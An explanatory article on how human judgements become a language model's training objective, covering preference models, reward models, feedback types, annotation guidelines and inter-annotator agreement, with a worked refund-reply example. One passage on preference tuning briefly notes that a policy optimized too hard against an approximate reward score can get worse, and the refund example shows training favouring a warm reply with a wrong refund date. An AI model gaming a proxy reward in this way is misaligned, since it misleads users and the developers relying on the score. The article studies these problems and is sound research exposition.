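# How human labels and feedback become a learning system's training objective

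## From a person's judgement to a number the system is trained on

Machine learning produces a working system by adjusting a model, whereas programmers ordinarily write out a system's rules. A model is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph or a question, into an output, such as a category or a reply. The function contains adjustable numbers called parameters, and a large language model (a model that produces text) has billions of them. Training changes the parameters to improve another number, the training objective. A programmer can write the objective directly for some tasks, such as scoring points in a video game, but nobody knows how to do so for much of what people want from a language model. People can usually tell a useful reply from a useless one, so developers ask them to judge replies, record their answers and build the objective from those records. The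 people who give these answers are called annotators, whether they are paid workers, experts or users who click a thumbs-up.

The usual objective is a loss, a number that training lowers. For a single example, the loss measures how far the model's output is from a target based on one or more annotators' answers. The developer averages this loss over many examples. The training program then computes the gradient, which gives, for each parameter, how quickly the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. It moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with the next batch of examples. A person's opinion therefore affects the model only through its effect on the loss.

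Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and so to every possible reply. It can therefore be treated as a policy, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that assigns probabilities to the possible actions in each situation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) illustrates this with a thermostat. The situation is the room's temperature, the actions are turning the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first the heater switches on and off at random, but over many trials the policy shifts towards the actions that earned reward. For a language model, the actions are replies. The model generates several, each one is scored, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring replies more probable.

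### From opinion to parameter

Every method that trains on human judgement follows the same steps. A person forms a judgement, and an interface records part of it as an answer. A feedback model, which is the assumed probability of each answer given what the person values, turns the answer into evidence. A loss scores the system against that evidence, and a gradient step updates the system's parameters. Developers often leave the feedback model unstated. For example, anyone who trains an image classifier on the label "cat" assumes that people answer "cat" when there is a cat and seldom otherwise.

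*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes the whole process. Annotators watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and took three to five seconds to pick the better clip. They could also call the clips equal or say that they couldn't compare them. The database stored each judgement as the two clips and a pair of weights, with all the weight on the preferred clip or half on each for a tie. It left out pairs that an annotator couldn't compare.

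For the feedback model, the researchers assumed that each moment of behaviour has a hidden reward, that people are more likely to prefer the clip with the higher total, and that the probability depends on the gap between the two totals (the Bradley-Terry model). They added a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people make mistakes at a steady rate even when the better clip is obvious. This caps any predicted probability at 95%, which limits the penalty when someone carelessly picks the clearly worse clip. The loss was cross-entropy, the standard penalty for giving low probability to the answer that people gave.

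In this method, people's judgements lead to two updates. One fits a reward model, a network that learns from the judgements to give behaviour a numerical score. The other changes the policy to earn higher scores, and the new policy supplies new clips for people to compare. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) describes the same loop as four repeated phases (collect behaviour, ask for preferences, infer the reward, improve the policy) and calls the Bradley-Terry formula "a widely used approximate model for human data". The formula is a convenient assumption about how people choose, and the less accurate it is, the less meaningful the scores are.

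### Seven votes for the wrong reply

Suppose a shop is training an assistant, and a customer asks how to get a refund on a pair of boots. The shop's policy allows refunds for 30 days. Reply A is short and correctly tells her to bring the boots and the receipt within 30 days. Reply B is longer and warmer. It thanks her for writing, sympathises about the boots, explains how to return them, and wrongly says she has 60 days. The developer shows both replies to ten annotators. Three open the policy page, notice the error and choose A. The other seven don't open it and choose B, which reads like better customer service.

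The record holds the customer's question, the two replies and ten choices. Let *p* be the probability, according to the reward model, that an annotator picks B. The average loss over the ten votes is

$$\text{loss} = -\bigl(0.7\log p + 0.3\log(1-p)\bigr)$$

At *p* = 0.5, an even guess, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.61 at *p* = 0.7 and rises to 0.76 at *p* = 0.9. Training on these votes therefore moves *p* towards 0.7, which under the Bradley-Terry formula means B's score is about 0.85 higher than A's. The three votes for A reduce B's lead but don't remove it. Reinforcement learning then favours replies with high scores, so it favours B over A and makes replies like B more probable.

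The policy page appears nowhere in that formula. A second team of ten might all read the page, and seven of them might still decide that a friendly reply with a wrong date serves the customer better, perhaps because they know the shop honours late returns anyway. If their votes were identical to the first team's, the loss, gradient and updated model would be the same. The votes don't record the annotators' reasons, so no calculation from the votes alone can distinguish the first majority's mistake from the second's deliberate choice.

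Developers can record more than which reply an annotator prefers, such as the reasons for the choice, but this information affects training only if the loss function uses it. Lambert describes an early interface at the AI company Anthropic on which annotators marked the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale and could attach notes about the conversation. Training still reduced each preference to a binary signal. Lambert also cautions that the reply practitioners label "chosen" is often incorrect and merely better than the alternative shown.

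### How the chain reached language models

Supervised classification came first. An annotator names what is in an example, and training raises the probability of that name. The standard teaching case is MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The University of Cambridge's *Labelling* (2024), a lecture for computer science students, uses it to show that such labels look objective partly because the collection leaves out ambiguous shapes and things that aren't digits. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues had people compare behaviours instead of naming things, and taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with about an hour of human feedback. Stiennon and colleagues applied the approach to written summaries in 2020. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) then extended it to instructions in general. To train the resulting model,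 InstructGPT, forty contractors wrote demonstrations (replies for the model to imitate) and ranked the model's outputs. Annotators preferred the outputs of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The paper describes these preferences as those of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)". ChatGPT, released at the end of that year, used nearly the same method. According to Lambert, training recipes have since added many more rounds and now rely heavily on text and judgements that other models produce.

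### Where human judgement enters current training

A language model starts with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token across a vast body of mostly web text. People wrote that text, but not to judge the model. The pretrained model continues documents but doesn't reliably answer questions. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Llama 3.1 405B gave the right name, then continued with text about governors, gambling legislation and calendar trivia. The Allen Institute for AI built Tülu 3 405B on the same base, and that model answered in two sentences. The difference comes from post-training, which means all training after pretraining. Lambert divides it into three kinds of optimisation.

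Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining but on different text. The text consists of prompts paired with good replies, and training raises the probability of each token of the reply. Human judgement enters through whoever writes the replies and whoever chooses the prompts. For the refund question, somebody at the shop would write the reply the shop wants to send. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts at this stage. Tülu 3 used around a million examples, most of them synthetic, with replies from models such as GPT-4o. Lambert thinks synthetic replies have largely replaced human-written ones at this stage, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. Where they have, people contribute less directly, through the choice of prompts and filters and through the training of the models that wrote the replies.

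The ten votes on the boots would be used in preference tuning, which trains on comparisons. Each comparison records that an annotator preferred one output to another for the same prompt. Preference tuning works on whole replies, whereas fine-tuning works token by token. Most versions also include a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually a fixed copy from before this stage began. The penalty is included because the score only approximates what people want, and a policy optimized too hard for it can get worse. Models now make many of the comparisons as well. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while one from a strong model costs less than a cent. The leading companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, but they haven't made public how they mix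 the two kinds. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human judgements are noisy but have little systematic bias, while a model's judgements are consistent and biased. People can also err in the same direction, however, as the seven annotators who skipped the policy page did.

Reinforcement learning with automatically checked, or "verifiable", rewards usually doesn't use a reward model. Instead, a program compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known one, or runs the model's code against a set of tests, and returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. People don't judge the individual replies. They exercise their judgement earlier, when they choose the problems, supply or approve the reference answers and decide what the tests should check. A checker for the refund question might look for "30 days". It would give A a 1 and B a 0, reversing the annotators' verdict. It would also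 give a 1 to a curt or insulting reply with the right number, because whoever wrote the checker decided in advance that the number was what mattered. For tasks with no single checkable answer, a similar approach uses rubrics, which are lists of written criteria that another model uses to grade each reply.

These stages don't come in a fixed order. DeepSeek began training R1, its 2025 reasoning model, by fine-tuning on examples of worked reasoning, followed by a long period of checked-reward training. It then returned to fine-tuning, on about 800,000 samples, and finished with a mixture of checked rewards and preference scores. Several 2026 recipes, including Xiaomi's and Nvidia's, first train separate specialist models for domains such as mathematics and coding. They then train one final model to match the specialists' token probabilities on text that the final model generates. In that last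 stage the target comes from the specialists, so a person's judgement about a refund reply would affect the final model indirectly, through a specialist that had trained on it.

### Two views of an annotator's answer

Researchers disagree about what the recorded answer is. On the data-resource view, a label measures a fact or preference that is already fixed, and the work is to collect, clean and use up these measurements. The University of Cambridge lecture connects this view with the statistical assumption that a natural law underlies the data and that labels provide the "ground truth" for it.

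On the two-way view, people instruct the system through labelling, while the system and the task change what people say. The same lecture treats a label as an instruction by example, and lists as one problem of labelling that people define and refine their concepts as they go.

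## Choosing what to ask people for

The shop in the refund example asked ten annotators which of two replies they preferred. It could instead have asked whether each reply gives the right refund period, how good each reply is out of five, or what they would have written themselves. The choice matters because training can only use the information in their answers. The table applies the main options to the refund question.

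| Type of answer | What the person does | What it costs | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class label | Marks the refund period "correct" or "incorrect" | Little time per reply, unless the annotator has to look something up; somebody must define the categories first | Whether the reply belongs to a category the developer thought of beforehand |
| Rating | Scores one reply, often from 1 to 5 | Little time, but annotators need a shared idea of what each score means | Roughly how good a reply is by itself, including when every reply is bad |
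| Comparison | Picks the better of two replies | Reading two replies for one answer | Small differences in quality, but not whether either reply is good |
| Demonstration | Writes the reply the shop should send | More time and skill than judging a reply | A complete good reply, including qualities nobody thought to ask about |
| Correction | Changes "60 days" to "30 days" in reply B | Less than a new reply if the fault is small | Where the fault is and what should replace it |
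| Critique | Writes "the refund period is wrong" | Writing time, plus the work of turning prose into something a loss can use | The reason for a judgement |
| Written criteria | Writes "must give the period as 30 days" once, for many replies | Expert time at the start, then little per reply | What the writer thinks matters, but only in the cases the writer foresaw |

The question also affects what people check. Seven of the shop's annotators preferred B because they never opened the policy page. If the shop had asked them to label the refund period correct or incorrect, they would have had to open it. The imaginary second team, which knew the date was wrong and preferred B anyway, would have answered "incorrect" and still voted for B. The two teams' votes were identical, but a label alongside each vote would have shown the difference between them.

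### One formula for many kinds of answer

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) proposes combining these different kinds of answers in one calculation by treating each as a choice. The person could have done something else, and people tend to do what leads the system to behave in ways they value. Reward is the hidden number that represents how much they value that behaviour.

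Applying the idea takes three steps. The developer first lists the options the person could have chosen, which is the choice set *C*. The developer then maps each option to behaviour by the system, because pressing a button or speaking a sentence has no reward of its own. Jeon and colleagues call this mapping the grounding function, ψ. Finally, the developer assumes that the probability of an option is proportional to the exponential of its reward:

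$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(\psi(c)))}{\sum_{c' \in C}\exp(\beta\, r(\psi(c')))}$$

The number β represents how reliably the person picks high-reward options. Suppose an annotator chooses among three replies with rewards 2, 1 and 0, and β is 1. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If β is 0, the annotator picks at random, and each reply has a probability of one third. At β = 2 the best reply's probability rises to 0.87, and at β = 5 it exceeds 0.99. In the limit as β goes to infinity, the person never errs, and each answer becomes a strict constraint that the chosen behaviour has at least as much reward as every alternative.

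The system infers the reward from the observed choice using Bayes' rule, giving more probability to the reward functions under which that choice was likely.

A comparison is the simplest case. The choice set is the two outputs shown, each output maps to itself, and the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model from the previous section.

For a demonstration, the choice set is everything the person could have produced, even though no one listed the options. For a written reply, that set includes every possible text, so the sum in the denominator has too many terms to compute exactly. Researchers approximate it, for example by sampling alternatives.

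Jeon and colleagues illustrate corrections with a person who pushes a moving robot arm. The choice set is all the pushes the person could have given. Each push maps to a full path, which bends the robot's original path smoothly through the new position and keeps both ends fixed. A push at one moment is therefore evidence about the whole movement. In a simpler version, the choice set contains only the original path and the improved one, so the correction becomes a comparison.

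A person who can switch a robot off chooses between pressing the button and not pressing it. Not pressing it maps to the path the robot was about to complete, and pressing it maps to the path so far, followed by standing still. If completing the path has a reward of −2 and stopping has a reward of 0, then at β = 1 the person presses the button with probability 0.88. A robot that has been switched off can therefore infer that its plan was probably worse than stopping.

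The choice set matters for language too. A robot that never moves satisfies the instruction "Do not go into the water." But someone who wanted it to stay still could have said "Stay still," and including that sentence in the choice set makes staying still a less likely reading of the original instruction.

Learning from ratings requires an assumption about how people choose them, because a 4 out of 5 doesn't correspond to any particular behaviour. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the annotator forms a noisy impression of the reward and reports a 4 if that impression falls between two cutpoints. The system can learn the cutpoints from the data. They needn't be evenly spaced, since people may see a bigger difference between 3 and 4 than between 4 and 5.

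### How much information one answer carries

Information theory measures an answer by how much it reduces uncertainty. One bit is the amount needed to settle a question with two equally likely answers. If an annotator gives the right answer with probability *q*, and both answers were equally likely beforehand, one comparison provides

$$I = 1 + q\log_2 q + (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

bits. An annotator who is right 70% of the time provides about 0.12 bits per answer, and one who is right 95% of the time provides about 0.71. It therefore takes at least six answers from the first annotator to match one from the second. It takes more if the annotators make the same mistakes, as those who skipped the policy page did.

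Accuracy depends on the pair as well as the person. With β at 1, an annotator picks the better reply 73% of the time when the rewards differ by 1, and 88% of the time when they differ by 2. Annotators are more accurate on pairs with an obvious winner, but the developer can often predict those answers. If the developer is already 90% sure which reply is better, even the 95% annotator provides only about 0.30 bits. The most useful pairs are ones the annotator can judge reliably but whose answer the developer can't predict.

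Developers can also get more out of each reading by asking annotators to rank several outputs, which is called setwise comparison. Ranking four replies gives an order for all six pairs. The ranking can carry up to 4.6 bits, because there are 24 possible orders, whereas a single comparison can carry at most one. The choice formula extends to rankings if the developer treats each ranking as a series of choices, in which the annotator picks the best reply, then the best of the rest, and so on. For three replies with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the correct order has a probability of 0.67 × 0.73, or about 0.49. The six pairs from a ranking of four aren't independent, though, because an annotator who misreads one reply may get three of them wrong. Longer sets are also harder to keep in mind.

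How much a person can convey in total, whatever the question, is a separate matter that belongs to the debate over the two-way view.

### Ratings against comparisons

A rating has the clear advantage of meaning something by itself, but annotators need to agree on what a 3 means. Comparisons don't require that agreement. Testing which works better is difficult because most datasets contain only one of the two, or contain both but for different replies.

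In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected both ratings and preferences for the same prompts and replies. Annotators first rated each reply from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. They then chose the better reply and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They couldn't declare a tie, although they could reject both replies as invalid. The researchers trained reward models on each kind of judgment, starting from the same 70-billion-parameter language model, and tested them on RewardBench, which has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse reply.

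The model trained on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0. The best model trained only on comparisons scored 92.7, using a loss that included the strength of each preference. Without preference strength in the loss, the score fell to 91.5. Training on ratings first and comparisons afterwards gave 93.7. These differences are small, and the researchers concluded that the choice between ratings and comparisons matters less than whether the loss uses everything the annotators recorded.

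Ratings and comparisons picked up different things. When two replies had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. A five-point scale is too coarse to record such differences. However, the same people did both tasks and always rated the replies before comparing them, so the ratings may have influenced the preferences.

Annotators also wrote explanations for their preferences, which allowed a test of a simple use of critiques. A model trained to write the explanation and then name the better reply scored 88.1, compared with 90.0 for one trained only to name the better reply. The test used about 6,600 free-form examples from general conversation, so it is weak evidence against critiques, but it suggests that richer answers from annotators don't automatically help.

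Agreement among the raw preferences was modest, at 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers then kept the three most similar answers for each pair and dropped pairs where even those were far apart, which raised the score to 0.84. Some of that increase is automatic, because discarding the answers that disagree most raises agreement.

Later experiments with simulated annotators haven't found a type of feedback that is generally best either. Baur and colleagues found that ratings were the best single type for balancing a pole on a cart, while comparisons were modestly useful alone and more useful when combined with other types.

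### Which type narrows down the reward fastest

Developers can also use the choice formula to decide what to ask next, by estimating how much each possible question would reduce uncertainty about the reward and asking the one that would reduce it most. Jeon and colleagues tried a version of this with demonstrations and comparisons on simulated 25-by-25 grids. Demonstrations worked better early on, when the system had little information about the reward, and comparisons worked better later, for refining the estimate. Using both left less uncertainty than demonstrations alone and reduced it in fewer steps than comparisons alone.

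*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found a similar reversal when it measured how many reward functions remained possible after error-free feedback of a single type. With five queries, demonstrations ruled out the most reward functions, because each one shows that its path is better than many alternatives. With unlimited queries, comparisons ruled out the most, because they can rank any two paths, including two bad ones that no expert would demonstrate. Emergency stops ruled out the fewest in both cases. Even unlimited feedback in a single environment left some reward functions indistinguishable, so adding a new environment may help more than asking many more questions in the same one.

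These results count queries, but a demonstration usually takes more work than a comparison. If writing one good refund reply takes as long as judging ten pairs, the demonstration is the better choice only if it rules out more than those ten comparisons would. Jeon and colleagues note that a developer can include the work each query takes in the calculation.

### Combining types

The largest comparison, *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025), covers six types of feedback in ten simulated environments, including walking bodies, a robot arm and highway driving. In place of human annotators, the researchers used programs that had access to the true reward. The programs produced ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections and two kinds of "descriptive" feedback, one that scores groups of similar situations and one that compares them. Each type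 had a dataset of about 10,000 items. The researchers trained a reward model on each type, then used each reward model to train a policy.

Descriptive feedback generally worked best, although demonstrations worked better on a swimming task. Comparisons, the usual choice for language models, had no general advantage. When the researchers added errors, reward models based on ratings and comparisons lost more accuracy than those based on descriptions. But the programs computed each description by averaging the true reward over a group of situations, and Metz and colleagues acknowledge that such answers would be difficult to collect from people. Ten thousand demonstrations would also cost far more than ten thousand ratings.

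Averaging the six reward models matched the best single feedback type on one running task, but did no better than the typical single type on a walking task. Baur and colleagues attribute such failures to training the reward models separately, which puts their rewards on different scales, so an average can combine them badly. Their method trains one reward model on demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops together, with a separate probability formula for each type. It outperformed averaging wherever they compared the two.

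The model that combined feedback types was best or nearly best in four of six environments, but it also received more feedback in total than the models it was compared with. A second test therefore used equal budgets. In the control tasks, combinations still matched or beat the best single type, but in the small grid worlds, devoting the whole budget to one informative type often worked better.

Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, also divided a fixed budget. For example, a half-and-half mixture used half as many comparisons as the comparison-only runs and half as many demonstrations as the demonstration-only runs. Their method, LEOPARD, treats a good demonstration as better than whatever the policy has done so far and a bad one as worse, instead of summing over every possible behaviour. The table gives the average final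 score over 16 runs in each environment, excluding a few extreme runs in Cliff Walking. Higher is better, and scores are comparable only within a column.

| Feedback | Half Cheetah | Cliff Walking | Lunar Lander | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 4,960 | −252 | −163 | 1,510 |
| Good demonstrations | 5,020 | 580 | −34 | 3,000 |
| Comparisons and good demonstrations | 5,650 | 670 | −140 | 2,630 |
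| Good and bad demonstrations | 2,870 | 883 | −169 | 754 |
| All three | 3,640 | 514 | −120 | 1,580 |

No mixture of feedback types was best on every task, and several of the differences were within run-to-run noise. Combining comparisons with good demonstrations was never the worst choice, so it is a reasonable default when a developer can't test the alternatives. The method of combining the types mattered more than the choice of mixture. The standard approach, which trains on demonstrations first and comparisons second, scored at most 1,540 on Half Cheetah, while LEOPARD scored 5,650 with the same two types.

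### Whether people choose this way

Only the experiments by Wang and colleagues used answers from real people. The other experiments above used simulated annotators, and Brown and colleagues generated their comparisons from the same exponential formula that they then used to fit their reward model. Simulations can show that a method works if people follow the formula, but they can't show whether people follow it.

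Jeon and colleagues justify the formula for a developer who knows only how far a person's choices fall short of the best option on average. Of all the probability distributions that fit this fact, the exponential one adds the least further information. This makes it a sensible default in that case, but developers often know more about the person.

People judge behaviour relative to their expectations. Jeon and colleagues cite experiments in which people rewarded or punished a learner according to whether it did better or worse than they expected, so they could praise a behaviour one day and punish it the next. The order of the options may also matter. Wang and colleagues' annotators preferred the second reply in 41.6% of cases and the first in 36.5%. This may be because stronger models wrote more of the second replies, but if the order itself swayed people, the formula doesn't account for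 it.

Near-duplicates cause a different problem. If the three replies with rewards 2, 1 and 0 are joined by a paraphrase of the best one, the formula raises the probability of choosing that answer, in either version, from 0.67 to 0.80, although the annotator has no new reason to favour it. For demonstrations, the choice set contains every possible wording, so the result can depend heavily on how many paraphrases each idea has.

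The usual reply is that developers can estimate β and the choice set instead of guessing them. Baur and colleagues note that their method can infer β and the rating cutpoints along with the reward, and LEOPARD allows a different β for each source of feedback. This helps with careless annotators, but in a comparison β and the reward appear only as a product, so a careful annotator who sees a small difference can produce the same votes as a careless one who sees a large difference. To distinguish them, the developer needs more information, such as several annotators' judgments of the same pairs or answers to some questions with known answers.

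Combining types of feedback gives some protection when the estimate of one type's error is wrong. Baur and colleagues trained models that assumed the wrong amount of error in one type. In two of their grid worlds, the combined model kept at least 90% of its usual score when the misjudged type was comparisons, ratings or stops, while some models trained on a single type kept as little as 10%. When the misjudged type was demonstrations, the combined model kept only 38% to 50%.

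The choice set is harder to estimate. Researchers can see the options in a comparison, but not the alternatives that a demonstrator considered and rejected. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can make the inferred reward worse. Researchers often pick whatever set is convenient. Metz and colleagues compared demonstrations with random behaviour because it worked better than the other alternatives they tried. A developer could ask demonstrators which other replies they had considered, though this would take more of their time.

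Neither estimate solves the shop's problem. Suppose the system considers two possible reward functions. One is for accuracy and scores reply A 2 and reply B 0, and the other is for warmth and scores A 0 and B 2. If β is 1 and the two start out equally likely, seven votes for B and three for A make warmth almost 3,000 times as likely as accuracy. Lowering β to 0.1 still leaves odds of about 2 to 1 in favour of warmth. The annotators who skipped the policy page thought they were choosing a warm reply with the right date. The formula can represent this if the developer treats their vote as a choice of the reply they believed they were reading, but the shop would have to ask each annotator whether they had opened the policy page.

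## Writing the instructions and collecting the judgements

The shop can tell its annotators to open the policy page before they vote, and its software can log whether they did, so the shop doesn't have to ask them afterwards. But somebody has to decide in advance that the date matters, write that down and check that people act on it. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) treat this work as measurement with four stages. A team defines a concept, turns the definition into a task, has people do the task on particular items and examines the results for reliability (whether a repeat would give the same answer) and validity (whether the answer is right).

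Teams draft guidelines, choose and train annotators, try the task on a small sample, see where the annotators disagree, and rewrite the guidelines before paying for most of the data. They usually go through these stages more than once.

### One rule for everyone, or each person's own view

The shop first has to decide whose judgement it wants. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls guidelines prescriptive if every annotator must apply the same rule, and descriptive if annotators report their own view. The shop would be writing a prescriptive guideline if it told annotators to reject any reply with the wrong refund period, however friendly, and a descriptive one if it asked them which reply they would rather receive.

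The choice changes what the training target means. Suppose seven of ten annotators pick reply B again. Under the prescriptive rule, either seven people made a mistake or the rule was unclear, and the shop should find out which before it trains on the votes. Under the descriptive question, the 70% is the result. It estimates how common a preference for B is among people like these annotators, though ten people are too few for a good estimate. Röttger and colleagues cite a study that collected labels from 641 people, but for only 15 posts, and most datasets have far fewer annotators per item. The next section covers how to combine split votes.

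Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups and had every annotator label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" Its members agreed 73.9% of the time on average, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.20, where 0 is chance level. A second group judged whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines to consult, and reached 93.7% and 0.78. The third group answered the same question about criteria but had only a short definition. Its agreement was 72.5%, with a kappa of 0.15, no better than that of the people giving personal opinions. Asking annotators to apply set criteria therefore isn't enough to ensure that they do, because people without detailed guidelines seem to fall back on their own criteria.

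Detailed rules are hard to write. Röttger and colleagues mention leaked guidelines for Facebook's moderators that ran to 300 pages, and even those can't cover every post.

In the guidelines it published for InstructGPT, its 2022 model, OpenAI told contractors to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Outsiders can seldom compare training and evaluation instructions for newer models. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose developers have released all their human preference data along with the methods they used to collect it.

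### How instructions and layout change the answers

Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *The Science of Data Collection*, argue that labelling resembles answering a survey, and that decades of survey research should apply to it. Survey respondents have to understand the question, recall what is relevant, form a judgement and fit it to the options. Many take shortcuts, which survey researchers call satisficing. Like the seven annotators who skipped the policy page, they tend not to read instructions or click on definitions, especially when they think they already know the concept.

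Annotators who do read the instructions may follow them too closely. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied 14 datasets for which people had written questions after seeing a few examples in the instructions. On average, 73% of a dataset's examples shared one word pattern, and about 60% of the questions people then wrote followed it. In one dataset about the duration of events, all the examples used "how long", and so did 88% of the test questions, although "for how much time" would also have worked. To check this, the researchers asked ten people to write such questions with and without examples. "How long" appeared in 68% of the questions written with examples and 38% of those written without, so the examples increased the use of a phrase that people already used fairly often.

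The pattern also affected training. A version of the language model T5 trained only on questions with the dominant pattern averaged 55.9 on test questions that followed it and 42.2 on the others. A larger version's score dropped much less. Models are now much larger, but Lambert reports that developers still pay people to write prompts, which determine which topics the training covers. Examples in the instructions could narrow those prompts in the same way.

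Layout can change answers even when the wording stays the same. For *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), Kern, Eckman and colleagues recruited 917 annotators to label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. They gave everyone the same definitions but randomly assigned each person one of five layouts.

| Layout | Labelled hate speech | Labelled offensive |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
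| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

The same tweets received a quarter more hate speech labels under the fourth layout than under the first. In the last two layouts, annotators found less of whatever they looked for second, perhaps because they were tired.

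Kern and colleagues then trained BERT, an early language model, on each set of labels and tested it against labels from all five layouts. The model trained on the one-screen labels was the worst at recognising offensive language. Its balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on tweets with the label and on tweets without it, was 0.772, against 0.792 to 0.802 for the others. Eckman and colleagues conclude that separate screens give better models. For hate speech, however, the one-screen model scored 0.690, within the others' range of 0.681 to 0.704, so the conclusion holds for only one of the two labels. It is also unclear what "better" means, because layout effects are errors only if each tweet has one true label. Otherwise, whoever designed the screen has slightly changed the concept that the model learns.

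More recent work has found larger effects from what happens before labelling starts. In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) had 104 people rate the harmfulness of ambiguous posts about immigration, religion or gender on a five-point scale. A chatbot first interviewed some of them about their own experience of the subject and turned the conversation into a short personal narrative they could consult. The interviewed annotators gave an average rating of 3.12, compared with 2.78 for the others, and called 17.3% of posts clearly harmful, compared with 9.5%. They also agreed with each other less. The researchers take this as evidence that the interview brought out different views rather than simply pushing everyone towards one answer, but they accept that some annotators may have guessed what they were looking for. They also wrote the posts so that a reader's background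 would matter, and expect smaller effects on ordinary posts.

None of these experiments asked people to choose between two replies from a model. There is less evidence on such choices, and it is mixed. In the study by Wang and colleagues discussed earlier, annotators favoured the second reply, whereas *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found no bias towards either position.

### How much freedom a task gives annotators

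A designer may also misjudge how much room the task leaves for individual judgement. *Get Their Hands Dirty, Not Mine* (Zhu and Rzeszotarski, 2024) compares the freedom that the designers of four well-known datasets intended annotators to have with the freedom the annotators had. The two match in the Penn Treebank, where annotators mark each word's part of speech by strict linguistic definitions, and neither they nor the designers expected much room for interpretation.

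SQuAD's designers wanted varied questions and asked people to write five per paragraph in their own words. But each paragraph came from a Wikipedia article about a single topic, and nobody gave the annotators a reason to vary their approach. Many wrote similar, easy questions. In Jigsaw's dataset of toxic comments, variation is the problem, because moderators need a yes or no, but what people consider toxic depends on who they are.

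The remaining dataset is the most relevant to preference training. It consists of pairs of Reddit replies, with the more upvoted reply labelled as preferred. But Reddit users can upvote as many replies as they like and weren't asked to choose between the two, so a model trained on these pairs learns from choices that no one made. Zhu and Rzeszotarski didn't measure how much damage these mismatches do, so their analysis is more useful as a checklist for designers than as evidence about any particular model.

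The shop's instruction to "pick the better reply" leaves each annotator free to decide what "better" means and how much checking to do, even though the task has only two buttons.

### Choosing annotators and testing the task

OpenAI chose InstructGPT's contractors partly by how closely their answers on a screening test matched its researchers' own. This makes sense under prescriptive guidelines, because the contractors have to apply the researchers' rule. For a descriptive task, it would exclude people whose views differ from the researchers'.

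Recruiting annotators by background may affect their ratings less than designers hope. Half of Munir and colleagues' annotators had direct experience of the subject, such as having migrated. These annotators found the posts more relevant to themselves, but their harm ratings didn't differ detectably from the others'. With 104 participants, the study could have missed a modest difference.

The number of annotators matters too. Eckman and colleagues borrow a model from survey research in which each person's answers are slightly biased, and these biases average out across many people. Suppose the biases are independent and typically of size 1. If ten annotators each label a tenth of the data, the typical error in the average is 1/√10, or 0.32. If one of them labels half and the other nine share the rest equally, it rises to 0.53. A developer who lets the fastest worker do most of the job loses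 much of the benefit of hiring ten. Averaging also doesn't remove mistakes that everyone shares, such as not opening the policy page.

A pilot can catch such problems. Survey researchers spend weeks or months testing how people understand a draft question, and Eckman and colleagues recommend the same for labelling instructions. If the shop asked a few people what they took "better" to mean, it would soon hear that they took it to mean "nicer". It could add test items with known answers, such as pairs in which one reply has an obviously wrong date, and limit how many items each person labels. It could also record how people work, including the time they spend on each screen. *Tracing How Annotators Think* recorded how people read pairs of replies and found that annotators who agreed with each other re-read more often. Those who disagreed went back and forth between the two replies more often,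 which probably indicates indecision. Such records raise privacy concerns, but they can help identify doubtful votes that can't be detected from the votes alone.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items on which two annotators give the same answer, but some of that happens by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Suppose two annotators mark 100 replies as acceptable or unacceptable, give the same answer on 80, and each mark 80 as acceptable. If they had answered independently at those rates, both would have said "acceptable" on 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the replies and "unacceptable" on 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Chance agreement is therefore 0.68, and

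$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.80 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} = 0.375$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance.

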